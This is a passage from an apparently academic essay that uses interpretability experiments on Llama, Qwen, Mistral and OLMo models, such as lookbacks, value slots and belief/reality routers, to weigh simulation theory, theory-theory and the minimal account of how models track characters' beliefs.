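- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

If the activations at some layer differ for every story, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the story from them, calculate $b$ according to whichever graph we like, and store the result in the coordinates set aside for it. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation vector that makes the remaining layers give the answer the graph predicts. The test can therefore succeed even if the mindreading happens in the map rather than in the language model.

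Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their language task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The team also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that had never learned the task.

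With such a map, an experimenter could confirm both the theory-theory graph and the simulation graph on any network that answers questions about beliefs correctly. The minimal graph is less open to false confirmation, because the theorem covers only graphs that give the same answers as the network. If a network's answer is that Ana thinks her dentist is at the clinic, that is still evidence against the minimal graph, in which Ana registers the man himself.

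One reply is to allow only linear maps. As one of Sutter and colleagues' models learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while their most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, and they say they cannot formally justify preferring it. A linear search will also miss a belief that a model stores in a non-linear form.

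I think a better reply would be to test the map on new material, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that it works beyond the inputs used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed on names that had not appeared in training. An experimenter could learn the rotation from stories about Ana and cafés and test it on the story about Mei and her oyster.

Searches also need random controls, such as untrained networks, even when they use only linear maps. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, its accuracy stayed at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden layer was many times larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, take similar precautions in their search for belief states.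 They use only linear subspaces, compare each effect with that of random subspaces, and rely on patterns that a mere fit would be unlikely to produce, such as a subspace trained on one kind of belief also controlling another.

These replies make a false fit less likely but don't rule it out. They work best when the experimenter compares graphs using the same layer, number of dimensions and kind of map. If every graph scores close to 100%, the map is probably too flexible. If only one graph does well on new stories, its advantage is more likely to come from the network.

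### When simulation and theory-theory are the same graph

The other objection concerns the graphs themselves. The theory-theory graph has a separate function $f$ for working out beliefs, with its own store of knowledge $\phi$. But suppose the model's general reasoning function $g$ is itself a stored theory. A theory-theorist could then say that $f$ is $g$ and $\phi$ is $\theta$, which turns the theory-theory equations into exactly the simulation equations.

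Heal warned in the 1990s that simulation theory could collapse into theory-theory, and Martin Davies and Tony Stone also examined this collapse. The argument depends on an influential view of tacit knowledge, on which a person can know a theory without being able to state it if the causal structure of their mind matches the structure of the theory's inferences. Anyone who reasons systematically has a mind whose structure matches some theory of reasoning. A simulator therefore tacitly knows such a theory and uses it to predict other people, which is what theory-theorists say mindreading is.

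Simulationists can reply that the argument makes "theory" too broad. The knowledge in $\theta$ that places Ana's dentist at the clinic is about dentists, clinics and promises to stay somewhere, not about beliefs. Someone who counts all systematic reasoning as a theory of mind gives up Heal's contrast between bank rates and thoughts about bank rates, and would have to say that a person who has never thought about anyone's mind already has a theory of mind.

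Theory-theorists can avoid the collapse by keeping Stich and Nichols's criterion of a separate store. The graphs then differ in whether $\theta$ has an arrow into $b$, and an experimenter can test for that arrow by editing the model's knowledge. But this test does not distinguish simulation from the modest version of theory-theory, which the test with Ben's whale could not rule out either.

That modest version needs a graph of its own:

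$$b = c\left(g(e_A;\theta);\kappa\right).$$

The model reasons from A's evidence with its ordinary reasoning process, and then a function $c$ corrects the result using $\kappa$, the model's knowledge of how other people differ from it. In the example of the bat in Ben's attic, disabling $\kappa$ should make the model attribute its own view of bats to Ben, without changing its answer about whether bats can see. Disabling the relevant part of $\theta$ should change both answers.

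If $\theta$ affected $b$ and the experimenter could find nothing that behaved like $\kappa$, pure simulation would be the better description. If $\theta$ had no effect on $b$, the model would have a separate theory. If both $\theta$ and $\kappa$ mattered, simulationists could describe $\kappa$ as the adjustment they have always said a simulator makes, while theory-theorists could call it a small theory of mind. The two sides would then accept the same causal graph and disagree only about what to call $\kappa$.

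## How one language model looks back to find what a character saw

The graphs for Ana and her dentist are hypothetical. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (ICLR 2026), Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested a causal model of belief tracking on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model that Meta released in 2024. They proposed a procedure Llama might use to answer questions about what characters believe, then checked its steps by swapping activations between stories.

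### Stories about drinks

Such swaps need pairs of stories that differ in one respect and still make sense, and existing benchmarks rarely provide them. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes is in one of the containers. In one version of the task, neither character sees what the other does. In another, the story also states who can observe whom.

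| What does this character believe the container holds? | Neither sees the other | Bob can observe Carla, but she can't observe him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, the bottle | Beer | Beer |
| Bob, the cup | Unknown | Coffee |
| Carla, the cup | Coffee | Coffee |
| Carla, the bottle | Unknown | Unknown |

Prakash and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because it performed well in both settings. They ran the swaps only on stories that the model answered correctly, using 80 for each experiment.

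The task is easier than the Sally-Anne task in two ways. The prompt states that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" when the character has no belief about the container. Each container is also filled only once, so no character is mistaken. A model could answer every question by checking whether the character has access to the fact, then reporting the fact if so and "unknown" if not. CausalToM therefore tests whether a model can track what a character doesn't know, while only BigToM includes the false beliefs that Dennett asked for.

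### Pointer, address and payload

A language model processes a story before it receives the question. Labeling each piece of information and fetching it when needed takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance. Prakash and colleagues call their version of this method a lookback.

In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token and sits beside the content that may be needed later, which is the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs that content. An attention head at the later position $t$ then gives each earlier position $s$ a weight

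$$\alpha_{t\to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the activations at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training, and $d$ is the size of the vectors the head compares. If $h_t$ contains a pointer and $h_s$ the matching address, the weight is large, and the head carries the payload from $s$ to $t$.

The reference information in these stories consists of ordering IDs, which are patterns in a small subspace of a token's activations that mark it as the first or second of its kind, whatever the word is. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.

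### From Carla's cup to "coffee"

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and neither character can see the other. The model has 80 layers, and according to Prakash and colleagues it finds the answer in these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers hold their ordering IDs. Carla is the second character, and the cup is the second object.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the model has copied these two IDs to the token "coffee", where they form an address. Beside them is the ordering ID of the coffee itself, "second state", as the payload. The token "beer" holds the corresponding IDs for Bob and the bottle.
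3. By layer 34, the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question have passed their IDs to the last token of the prompt, a colon after the word "Answer". Together these form a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so attention heads bring "second state" to the colon. This is the binding lookback.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, "second state" serves as a new pointer. It leads back to "coffee" again, and this time the heads bring the word. This is the answer lookback.

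The model identifies the drink it needs by position, about 20 layers before it retrieves the drink's name. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second object and matches neither address. The published pseudocode has no line for this case, so it doesn't explain how a failed match leads the model to answer "unknown".

### The swaps that support the procedure

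Prakash and colleagues tested the last step first. They paired the story above with one in which Carla acts first, filling the cup with tea, and Bob then uses another drink. When, after layer 56, they replaced the activations at the colon with those from the second story, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the same replacement produced "beer", which neither run had given, because the activations there contained "first state" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

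The test of the binding lookback is more informative, because the two stories have the same characters, containers and drinks. Only the order of the two sentences differs, so the model answers "coffee" to both. The researchers took the activations at "beer" from the story where beer comes second and put them at "beer" in the story where it comes first, and did the reverse for "coffee". Each word received activations from the same word. If the model had linked each drink to its owner's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee". It changed to "beer", most reliably when the swap was made in layers 33 to 38. After the swap, "beer" had the address for the second character and the second object, the address the model looks up when asked about Carla's cup.

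Two further experiments tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. In the first, the researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the character and container tokens. The model mostly gave the same answer, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. In the second, they also held the activations at the drink tokens at their original values, so only the pointer could change, and the model named the other drink.

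Swapping all the activations at a token moves a lot of information at once, so the team also looked for smaller subspaces. They collected activations from 500 stories and computed the main directions along which these vary, which gave at most 500 candidates in a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions. Then they trained a mask to keep as few of these directions as possible while still producing the answer that the causal model predicts. For the answer lookback, swapping only the chosen subspace had the same effects as swapping everything. The mask can only choose from a fixed list of directions, while distributed alignment search can rotate the activations freely. The mask therefore has less room to create a fit that isn't in the model, and Sutter and colleagues' warning about overly flexible maps applies less to it.

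### When Bob can see Carla

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for stories that specify who can observe whom. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about observation. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question's tokens as a pointer.

To test this, they paired a story in which one character can't see what the other does with a story in which that character can. They wanted the model's answer to change from "unknown" to the drink.

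| Where they swapped activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about observation | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | All layers after 10 |

Neither swap works alone between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, since a swap at one place leaves the old address or pointer at the other, and they conclude that the lookback happens in those layers. But the same gap would appear if the model copied the information to the question gradually, with different heads in different layers, because either swap would then replace only part of it. The experiment has no result that rules out simple copying, as "beer" did, so the evidence for the visibility lookback is weaker than for the other two.

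The lookback's payload, the information it retrieves, is also uncertain. When the researchers prevented the second sentence about observation from attending to earlier sentences, swaps succeeded less often, even in layers where the characters' ordering IDs had already formed. They suspect that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being observed, but they can't determine this from stories with two characters.

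If they are right, the model has no separate record of what Bob believes about the cup. It finds that Bob can observe Carla, fetches her ordering ID, and looks up the drink stored with it. This gives the right answer in CausalToM because Bob sees everything Carla does. In a harder story, Carla fills the cup with coffee while Bob watches, then replaces the coffee with tea after he leaves. Bob believes the cup holds coffee, and his registration also links the cup to coffee, but a model that borrowed Carla's latest record would answer "tea". Steele and colleagues found that beliefs the story states outright need no lookback of this kind.

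### Other models and other stories

The same swaps produced similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller one from another developer. Prakash and colleagues lacked the computing power to search for subspaces in these models, so the evidence from them comes only from swapping everything at a token.

Another set of stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer when no character observed another, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same two lookbacks to do so. None of the models could reliably answer when some characters observed others, so the visibility lookback doesn't give them a general ability to work out who knows what.

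Llama-3-70B seems to do the same things in similar layers when it reads the BigToM stories. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the experiments cover fewer steps because the stories don't allow all the swaps.

| What the swaps located | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| The last token holds the position of the answer | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| The last token holds the answer itself | After 56 | After 59 |
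| Swapping the sentence about observation works alone | 10 to 23 | Up to 17 |
| Swapping the question works alone | After 31 | After 26 |

One of these swaps used the story about Noor's milk, for which the model had answered "almond milk", the second state mentioned. The researchers replaced activations from this story with activations from an unrelated one, whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first state mentioned. The model then answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. The replacement activations held the answer's position, and the model applied that position to Noor's story.

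This could explain some earlier results. In BigToM stories, the original state comes first and the changed one second, so a vector that favoured the first state would improve answers about false beliefs and worsen answers about true ones. The steering vectors that Zhu and colleagues applied to Mistral had this effect on the backward task. Nobody has checked whether those vectors contain ordering information.

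The model follows similar steps in both sets of stories, but the subspaces it uses differ significantly. For example, it encodes the position of the answer in one subspace for CausalToM and another for BigToM. A probe or steering vector made from the CausalToM subspace would therefore probably fail on BigToM, which conflicts with theory-theory's requirement of a common format.

### How the procedure compares with the three theories

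Of the states the three theories propose, registrations are closest to what the model stores. The entry at "coffee" connects a character, an object and the object's state, and a character who can observe another gains access to the other's entry. The entry also covers contents, which a record of locations could not, and the model answers "unknown" for someone who has never encountered them. Both results are consistent with the minimal account, because registrations can cover contents too, and someone who has never encountered an object has no registration of it.

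Mistakes about identity would be a better test, and ordering IDs could be used to run it. In the story about Lena's search for the masked singer, "Rex" and "Tom" are the same man. The test would check whether the model gives the second name a new ordering ID.

- If it always does, it files its records by name and will send Lena to the theatre whether or not she knows that Rex is Tom.
- If it gives both names one ID because the reader knows they are the same man, it will send her to the café in both versions, as a registration would.
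- If the IDs match only when Lena knows, the model is tracking how she thinks of him, which goes beyond the minimal account.

Theory-theory requires a variable for belief as such, and the causal model has none. Its inputs are the two characters, the two containers, the two drinks, and the character and container in the question. The word "believe" is not an input, so the procedure would also return "coffee" if the question were what Carla put in the cup. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes the believer as one component of the address, and nothing in the procedure marks the content as a belief.

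This doesn't prove that Llama-3-70B lacks such a variable. Every question in CausalToM asks what someone believes, so a state that marks questions about belief would be the same in both stories of every pair, and swapping it would change nothing. Detecting it would require pairing "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" with "What does Carla want the cup to contain?" in stories where the answers differ. The experiments also don't test the conditions on a belief variable that involve desires, predicted actions or reasoning back from an action.

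The visibility lookback is the closest thing to a theory, because it links what people see with what they believe. But the prompt stated that link. An experimenter could replace it with a false rule, such as that characters learn only about actions they can't observe. If the model's answers followed the false rule, and the same subspaces produced them, then in this task the lookback would be applying whatever rule the prompt gives.

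The experiments provide even less evidence about simulation. Simulation theory predicts that the machinery for questions about Carla's belief also serves questions about the world, but CausalToM has no question about what the cup actually contains. One could add that question and replace its activations at the colon, between layers 34 and 52, with those from a belief question. If the answer changed as the causal model predicts, both kinds of question would use the same answer lookback. That would be a modest kind of sharing, since the lookback only fetches a word. A simulator has to share the reasoning that leads from evidence to a conclusion, such as from "Ben thinks it is a whale" to "Ben thinks it has lungs", and no CausalToM question requires such reasoning.

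The procedure suggests another source of reality bias. Attention weights vary by degree, so a partial match can still attract some attention. The pointer for Bob and the cup matches the address at "coffee" on the object and the address at "beer" on the character. If the object counted for too much, the model would answer that Bob believes the cup holds coffee. This would look like a failure of quarantine, but the model would only have retrieved the wrong entry, without simulating Bob.

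### Binding in stories without minds

The strongest objection to reading this circuit as theory of mind is that models use something very similar when nobody's beliefs are involved. To understand "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to connect blue with the cup. Researchers call this binding, and it is the first step in entity tracking, or keeping track of the state of things in a text. According to Prakash and colleagues' project page, Qin Dai and colleagues found ordering IDs in 2024 using sentences such as "Box Z contains coffee". By editing activations in the subspace that encodes these IDs, they could change which contents a model associated with a box. Prakash and other colleagues also studied entity tracking in 2024 and found a step similar to the answer lookback.

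*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes the general pattern as "tag-and-retrieve". It examines cases where an object's state changes several times, and reports that models retrieve the relevant information at the last token and combine it there, instead of updating a picture of the world as they read. If models treat beliefs the same way, they may never hold a current record of what Bob believes and instead reconstruct it each time someone asks.

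Binding may also involve more than order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2026) combines three mechanisms in a causal model of how language models retrieve bound items, and the causal model's predictions agreed with the language models' next-token probabilities 95% of the time. Because CausalToM has only two items of each kind, it might not reveal mechanisms that matter in longer texts.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) provides evidence from the other direction. The researchers identified the units in 13 models that respond most to theory-of-mind tasks, disabled them, and tested the models on entity tracking. Based on the results, they suggest that theory of mind may rely partly on shared entity-tracking mechanisms.

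A control without characters would show how much of the lookback circuit is specific to minds. Suppose shop A stocks an opaque bottle of beer and shop B stocks an opaque cup of coffee. The question "What does the cup in shop A contain?" should get the answer "unknown", like the question about Bob and the cup. For the second setting, the story could add that shop A also stocks everything in shop B, but not the reverse. These questions have the same structure as those about Bob and Carla but don't involve beliefs.

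If the swaps produced the same answers in the same layers, the circuit would be a general way of finding a state from two labels, and a character would be just one kind of label. If the binding and answer lookbacks worked for shops but the visibility lookback did not, the visibility lookback would be the best candidate for something specific to minds. Finding different subspaces for shops and for characters would mean little on its own, because the subspaces already differ between CausalToM and BigToM, which are both about beliefs. (Photographs are a closer control, since they can be out of date, as beliefs can.)

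A shared circuit would not show that the model fails to track beliefs, since people presumably also use general-purpose memory to remember what Sally knows. Shared binding would be compatible with the minimal account, because a registration is itself a binding of this kind. Theory-theory also requires the entry to depend on what the character perceives and to combine with desires to predict action. CausalToM tests the first requirement with the rule supplied in the prompt, and doesn't test the second.

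## How belief and reality are kept apart when a question is answered

CausalToM has no question about what Carla's cup really contains, so the lookback experiments could not show how a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts. Steele and colleagues built their July 2026 preprint around that contrast. A typical story is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three sentences:

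- "Anna thinks the cup is" (the belief question, where the answer is blue)
- "In fact the cup is" (the reality question, where the answer is red)
- "The cup is" (the bare question, which doesn't mention anyone's view)

Each story mentions two of four possible colours in random order, so a model can't do well by repeating the only colour in the story or the most recent one. The main experiments used open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2), because smaller models couldn't do the tasks reliably. Most were base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Steele and colleagues therefore began the prompts with a few solved examples, worded differently from the test stories so that copying their pattern wouldn't help. The models then answered 82–98% of the belief questions and 97–100% of the reality questions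 correctly.

The proposed explanation has two parts. A value slot, a small set of directions in the activations at a colour word, holds the colour. A router, a small set of directions in the activations at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with what Anna believes or with what is true.

### A slot that serves belief and reality alike

To find the slot, Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. They trained a subspace on belief questions until copying its contents from a story with a different colour changed the answer about Anna to that colour. They then used the same subspace, without retraining it, on the reality question. If the subspace stored only beliefs, the swap should have left that answer alone. But it changed the answer about the real colour 89–95% as strongly as the answer about Anna's belief, compared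 with about 3% for a random subspace. The result held at five layers spread over the middle half of a 7B model, and with materials instead of colours.

This is not very surprising, because the swap is made at a colour word, and the easiest way to change what a model does with the word "blue" is to change which colour it takes the word to name. Any later step that uses the word would then give a different answer, whether the question was about Anna, the cup or a painting of the cup. The result does rule out the hypothesis that the model uses one code for believed colours and another for real ones.

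Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At every layer from 1 to 28, it could tell with perfect accuracy whether a word came from the belief clause or the reality clause. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model labels each colour as a belief or a fact, while the swaps would suggest that it doesn't. The two results are compatible, because the label can lie outside the directions that carry the colour. The probe's task was also easy, since "believes" or "In reality" comes just before each colour.

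Neither experiment shows whether the model uses the label. The model has to find "blue" rather than "red", and it could plausibly do so by searching for a label at each colour word. In the terms of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, the label would then be the address, the colour the payload, and the router the pointer. Steele and colleagues think the router may be close to a pointer, but say that confirming this would require testing how the attention heads match one position with another. A simpler experiment would swap the labels at the two colour words and leave the colours unchanged. If the model uses the labels, it should then say that Anna thinks the cup is red.

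### Beliefs that the text states and beliefs that the reader infers

Some stories state a belief directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". In others, the model has to infer the belief from what someone saw. For example, it should complete "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue".

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on asserted beliefs and another on derived ones. In base models, each changed the other kind of answer 74–97% as strongly as its own kind. The two have eight dimensions each and overlap in about three, where the matching directions are still 54 to 58 degrees apart, so the subspaces are related but not identical. The effects were more lopsided in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the asserted-belief subspace changed answers about derived beliefs only 47% as strongly as its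 own kind, compared with 89% in the other direction. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning added something to how the model represents derived beliefs.

Theory-theory requires the same kind of state to hold a belief however the agent came by it. The value slot fits this requirement in that it changes answers about both asserted and derived beliefs, but it also changes answers about reality. If it changes almost any answer that depends on a colour word, its success on both kinds of belief adds little support for theory-theory. Directions that changed both kinds of belief but left answers about the real colour alone would be better evidence, and the value slot is not made of such directions.

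Asserted beliefs and beliefs derived from what a character saw depend on different parts of the text. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the answer about her belief switched in about 99% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. When they followed "Anna believes the cup is blue" with a sentence about what Anna saw, the answer stayed the same in 100% of cases on the Qwen models and 95% on Mistral. They infer that an asserted belief enters the slot directly, while a derived belief enters through a lookback to what the character observed.

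The evidence for the second route is weaker than the evidence for the slot. Carol's correct answer depends on whom she saw, so any model that does the task well must change its answer accordingly, whatever happens inside it. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced the lookback to particular attention heads, and they borrow it from the earlier work on CausalToM.

A further test gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini conflicting evidence from the two routes. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone painted the object another colour. If the character saw this happen, the model switched to the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model usually kept the stated colour (84%). If the text stated the belief again after the character had seen the object painted, the model always went back to the stated colour. So the model seems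 to treat an assertion and a sighting as the same sort of evidence and to go by the latest one. Since GPT-4o-mini's activations are not public, outside researchers can't check whether this happens in a slot.

Psychologists also distinguish inferring a belief from storing it and using it. *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* (Yeung and Cheung, 2024) cites brain-imaging studies in which the same regions were active whether or not people had to infer the belief. An overlap between asserted and derived beliefs in a language model would resemble these findings in people, though shared brain regions are a much coarser measure than shared directions in the model.

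### The router

If the slot doesn't separate belief from reality, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked at the last token of the question. They took a story about a different object in a different colour, such as one in which someone believes that a bowl is green, and copied a few directions from the end of that story into the end of the bare question about Anna's cup. Without this change, the model would have answered "red".

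If those directions carried a colour, the model should output "green". If they carried an instruction to report the belief, it should output "blue", which the other story never mentions. It output "blue" in every case. Copying from a story about reality into the belief question had the opposite effect, changing "blue" to "red" every time. This worked on all the models.

The directions that switch an answer to belief are also different from those that switch it to reality, and each set had little effect when the researchers used it to make the other switch. For the slot and the routers, the table gives a subspace's effect on the other task as a share of its effect on its own task. For the routers, it gives the larger of the two shares.

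| Model | Value slot | Routers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 experiments, Steele and colleagues decided to count the routers as separate if this share stayed below 0.30. The rows for the two Qwen 7B models are less reliable than the others because these models answered the unmodified questions well enough to qualify for the experiment on only one of five story samples, while the 14B model qualified on all five.

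A successful swap shows that certain directions can control an answer, but not that the model normally uses them. The researchers therefore removed the matching router from ordinary runs. On OLMo-2, correct belief answers fell from 95.6% to zero and correct reality answers from 100% to 2.2%, because the model tended to give the other colour. Removing the wrong router, or a random subspace of the same size, had almost no effect. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in the same way from lower starting points (60% for belief and 77% for reality). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it is not tied to one verb.

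One control failed on the Qwen models, and the failure matters more than Steele and colleagues suggest. Copying the belief directions into a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers. The researchers attribute this to the copied activations being slightly unlike any the model would produce in that context, and treat it as a limitation of the technique. On Mistral the control was uninformative, because copying a random subspace disrupted the answers about as much.

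This control could have excluded a simpler explanation, that the signal just switches the answer to the other colour. Each story has only two colours, so such a signal would also turn "red" into "blue" on the bare question. On a question about Anna's belief, it would turn "blue" into "red", whereas a signal that selects Anna's belief would leave "blue" in place. The removal experiment makes the simpler explanation less likely, but adding a third colour to the stories would test it directly.

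The third colour could be what a second person believes. Only one person has a belief in these stories, so the router may select "what someone believes" without selecting whose belief it is. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is really red. A router copied from a question about Anna should produce "blue" if it selects her belief, but might produce "blue" or "green" if it only selects belief in general. Theory-theory and the minimal account both require a separate record for each person, so a router that only switches between belief and reality would satisfy neither.

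### What the bare question gets by default

When asked to complete "The cup is", every model gave the real colour most of the time (75–100%, depending on the model). This differs from the reality bias in Sally-Anne errors because someone who says "The cup is" without mentioning Anna is normally talking about the cup itself, and most people would also say "red". But the real colour isn't just a default answer when nothing in the question signals a belief, since removing a router destroyed the reality answers too.

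The default does suggest another way for reality bias to arise. If the question's wording doesn't activate the belief router strongly enough, the model may treat it like the bare question and report the truth, even though it has stored Anna's belief correctly. Base Qwen2.5-7B made errors of this kind on nested questions. In these, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is really red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. It got 9% right, tending to give the real colour. A prompt that walked it through the steps raised the score to 100%, so the model had the information it needed. If this explanation is right, strengthening the router without changing the prompt should also correct these errors. That would not work if the model had instead lost track of Ben's belief.

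In an almost identical experiment on people, reported in *The cost of thinking about false beliefs* (2008), adults read sentences giving an object's real colour and a man's false belief about it, then judged whether a picture accurately showed one or the other. They consistently had more difficulty judging pictures of reality, and usually pictures of his belief, than when his belief was about a different object. Changing how long they had to read made no difference. The paper concludes that the difficulty lies in holding the two in mind and using them, rather than in taking them in.

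That would fit a system that separates belief from reality when the question is asked, as the router does, but we would also expect it if two conflicting colours interfered with each other in memory. People do seem to have an advantage on questions about reality when the question is unexpected. Back and Apperly (2010), in *Two sources of evidence on the non-automaticity of true and false belief*, tested whether people track beliefs without being asked to. According to Butterfill and Apperly, participants answered unexpected questions about a character's belief more slowly than matched questions about reality, even when the belief was true.

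### Content and attitude

Theory-theory can easily describe the slot and the router. A belief is usually taken to be an attitude towards a content. In *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs*, for example, "The toy is in Box 1" is a content, and "A believes the toy is in Box 1" attributes a belief with that content. The slot could hold the content (blue), and the router could supply the attitude (believed, as opposed to true).

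The tests so far only require the router to distinguish belief from reality. Leslie's objection about hoping and pretending applies, since "Anna wants the cup to be blue" also attaches a colour to Anna. A belief router copied into a story in which she believes the cup is blue and wants it to be green should produce "blue". If it doesn't distinguish the two, it represents something broader than belief, such as "according to Anna". This may be the case, since Steele and colleagues report in their companion paper that routers also transfer between belief and contexts such as hypotheticals.

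Theory-theory requires the content of a belief to affect what people do, so the reading makes a further testable prediction. Suppose Anna wants a red cup and has a pot of red paint. She will paint the cup if she believes it is blue and leave it alone if she believes it is red. Changing "blue" to "red" in the slot should therefore change the model's answers about both what she thinks and what she will do. If she wants a blue cup and has blue paint, the same change should have the opposite effect on the predicted action. The preprint's stories don't test this, because the model only ever answers with a colour.

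In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it named. Intervening on another always changed the person, and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the reporting subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases. No one in these stories had a false belief, but if beliefs work the same way, an experimenter could change what the model says Anna believes without changing what it expects her to do. A theory-theorist would then have to find an earlier state that both answers depend on.

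### Shared machinery and quarantine

Simulation theory describes these results only loosely. A simulation theorist can point out that the model uses the same slot for Anna's colour and its own view of the cup, and can call the router the quarantine that keeps the two from mixing. But the two colours share only a storage format, and reading "blue" off the page takes no reasoning. The router also acts too late to be a quarantine, because both colours are already available at the end of the question. It is closer to the tag a simulator uses to track whose result is whose, and a theory-theorist would need that tag too. As it stands, the simulation reading makes no prediction that the experiments could have contradicted.

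Simulation theory would make a prediction that could fail if it claimed that the router changes the premise the model reasons from. In the story where Ben mistakes a basking shark for a whale, the model should complete "The animal breathes with" with "gills". With the belief router copied in from an unrelated story, a simulator would reason from Ben's premise and say "lungs", a word that the story doesn't contain. If the router changed the completion of "The animal is a" from "shark" to "whale" but left "gills" in place, it would only be choosing between words in the text. Like the test that edits the model's facts about whales, this one could count against simulation but couldn't favour it over the modest version of theory-theory.

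### Beliefs without an encounter

The asserted beliefs are the hardest for the minimal account to explain. Apperly and Butterfill require that the conditions for an encounter mention nothing psychological, and "Anna believes the cup is blue" describes no encounter. Anna may never have seen the cup, so there is no encounter to base a registration on, yet the models answer correctly. A defender could extend registrations to cover whatever a narrator says someone believes, just as they might be extended to cover what a colleague tells Noor. But a record based only on the word "believes", with no encounter, is hard to distinguish from a belief.

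Nested beliefs are a second difficulty, since a registration can't contain someone else's state of mind. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs kept 90% of its effect on questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, and one trained on nested beliefs kept all of its effect on questions about ordinary beliefs. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested question had its own router. Steele and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because each comes from one model. The text states Ben's belief directly, so the model may only need to find the colour that goes with his name.

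A more promising defence gives up the asserted beliefs and keeps the derived ones. On this view, the model gets Anna's belief by reading "Anna believes" in the text, but works out what Carol thinks from a record of what she saw. Errors about the two kinds of belief should then occur in different cases. Suppose Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue, but doesn't know that the cup is also the prize in the school quiz. Asked what colour Carol thinks the prize is, a model that tracks her registration of the object will answer "blue", and one that tracks her belief will answer that she has no idea. But if the text says "Carol believes the prize is green", both should answer "green".

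A lower score on the first kind of story would not by itself support the defence, because adults find such cases hard even when the text states the belief. Yeung and Cheung told people that an object was both a fork and a spoon, and that a man thought it was a fork. Participants then had to reject a picture showing him thinking of a spoon. They did so less accurately than when he had mistaken the object for a knife. To support the defence, the model would have to answer "blue", the wrong answer that a registration implies, and do so only for derived beliefs. If it said that Carol does not know what colour the prize is, the derived route would also be tracking more than registrations.

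## Whether the same parts handle photographs, fiction and counterfactuals

A reader of "Anna believes the cup is blue" has to keep the colour Anna has in mind separate from the cup's actual colour. "In the painting, the cup is blue" and "Yesterday the cup was blue" require the same separation, but neither is about anyone's mind. If a language model uses the same parts for all three sentences, those parts are not specialised for understanding people. Psychologists faced the same problem with children and with brain scans, and used photographs to study it.

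### Photographs that have gone out of date

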